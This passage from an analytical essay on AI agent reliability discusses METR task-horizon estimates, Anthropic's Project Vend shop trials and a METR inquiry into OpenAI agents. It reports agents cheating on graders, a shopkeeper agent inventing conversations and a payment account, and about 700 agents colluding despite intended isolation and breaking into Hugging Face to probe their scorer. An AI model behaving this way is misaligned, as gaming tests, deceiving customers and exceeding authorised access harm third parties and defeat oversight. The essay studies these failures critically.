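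A success rate of 50% is also far below what most companies would accept from an agent with access to a live system. For example, an agent that succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks and 80% of three-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about four minutes, if its success rate follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve in the logarithm of task length. Even a high average over many tasks wouldn't by itself meet Richens and Everitt's standard of robustness.

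METR's current tasks have become too short for the best models, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

On the illustrative curve, a horizon of 11.3 hours means success on 43% of 16-hour tasks, and a horizon of 270 hours means success on 91%. The 24-fold difference between the estimates would therefore come from how METR counts about half of the attempts at the longest tasks, and any estimate beyond the length of those tasks is an extrapolation. If cheating counts as success, the horizon measures how well a model can satisfy a grader. If it counts as failure, the horizon may understate what the model could have done honestly, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating.

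### A shop whose customers learn

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers in the office chat. It kept notes because its full history would have been too long to process. People from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, stocked the shop and secretly played the wholesaler.

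The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. No one had to trick the agent into these mistakes, which resemble those of the untrained model in AppWorld that guessed when it could have looked something up.

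But the customers were also Anthropic employees, who tried from the start to make the agent misbehave. Some talked it into issuing discount codes, and many others then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. Suppose an item costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, or $2.40 with a discount. If one customer in ten asks for the discount, the average profit is 94 cents. If nine in ten ask because they have heard that it works, the average profit is 46 cents. Each discount costs the shop 60 cents either way, so a single sale doesn't show that the policy is becoming expensive. The same kind of feedback occurs in performative prediction, except that these customers were looking for weaknesses.

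An employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were entitled to the 25% staff discount. The agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic didn't train the model on the shop's results, so the agent could retain lessons only through its notes and instructions.

In one episode, the agent made up a conversation with a non-existent employee of Andon Labs, and threatened to find another supplier when a real employee corrected it. It then claimed it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer. Its notes later recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. This looks like self-delusion, because the agent treated text it had written as evidence of what had happened. However, Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode, and a single case without a comparison can't establish the mechanism.

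Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes what happened after many changes. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the old model. The agent got a browser, a customer database and a way to collect payment before ordering. Its inventory now always showed what each item had cost. New instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent designed merchandise, and a third, based on the same model as the shopkeeper, acted as chief executive.

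After these changes, the agent became reliable at finding goods, setting profitable prices and completing sales, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic rates the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. But so many things changed at once that nobody can say how much the newer models contributed. Displaying costs gave the agent a fact it had lacked, as showing the memory graph did for the repair agent. The agent can use both the cost display and a checklist without understanding its customers any better.

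Discounts alone were a misleading measure of how well the chief executive worked. After its introduction, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up all the revenue from a sale instead of part of it. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic thinks that the shop may have become profitable in spite of the chief executive.

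Some of the progress on discounts came about because customers had grown tired of asking for deals and moved on to other tricks. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both the shopkeeper and the chief executive were ready to agree until another employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. A different employee persuaded the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the chief executive. The shopkeeper then announced that a member of staff was the real head of the business. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person for less than the minimum wage.

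The fixes for the old tricks didn't protect the agent from the new ones. A rule to look up costs helps the agent avoid selling at a loss, but it doesn't help the agent detect an invented vote. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful. An agent can learn to be very good at pleasing the person it is talking to and still run a shop badly.

People did most of the learning in this trial. They saw what went wrong, worked out why and changed the tools and instructions. They also stacked the shelves, approved purchases and helped the agents out of awkward situations with customers. The second phase shows that an agent can do useful work with this kind of support, but we don't know how the shop would have done without it. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who got their own installation, still found ways to get free goods.

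### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

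These agents had to find their way around systems that nobody had explained to them, and they shared what they learned over several days. Even one incident like this makes it hard to maintain that such agents can only repeat familiar sequences of actions. But they also believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved the task in the intended way, and METR's understanding is that OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check. So agents can investigate effectively and still act on a false causal model, and do great harm to others as a result.

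The incident doesn't show how often agents behave like this. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, and many of those involved had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The 700 also influenced one another, so they weren't independent cases. METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and its records omit a small part of the activity.

To estimate a rate, researchers need repeated trials. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported results from a new test based on the incident. The test measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. These are OpenAI's own results, and a score of zero doesn't rule out rare failures. After 100 independent trials without a failure, the true rate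 could still be as high as 3%. The test also covers a problem that people already knew about, as the shop's rules against discounts did.
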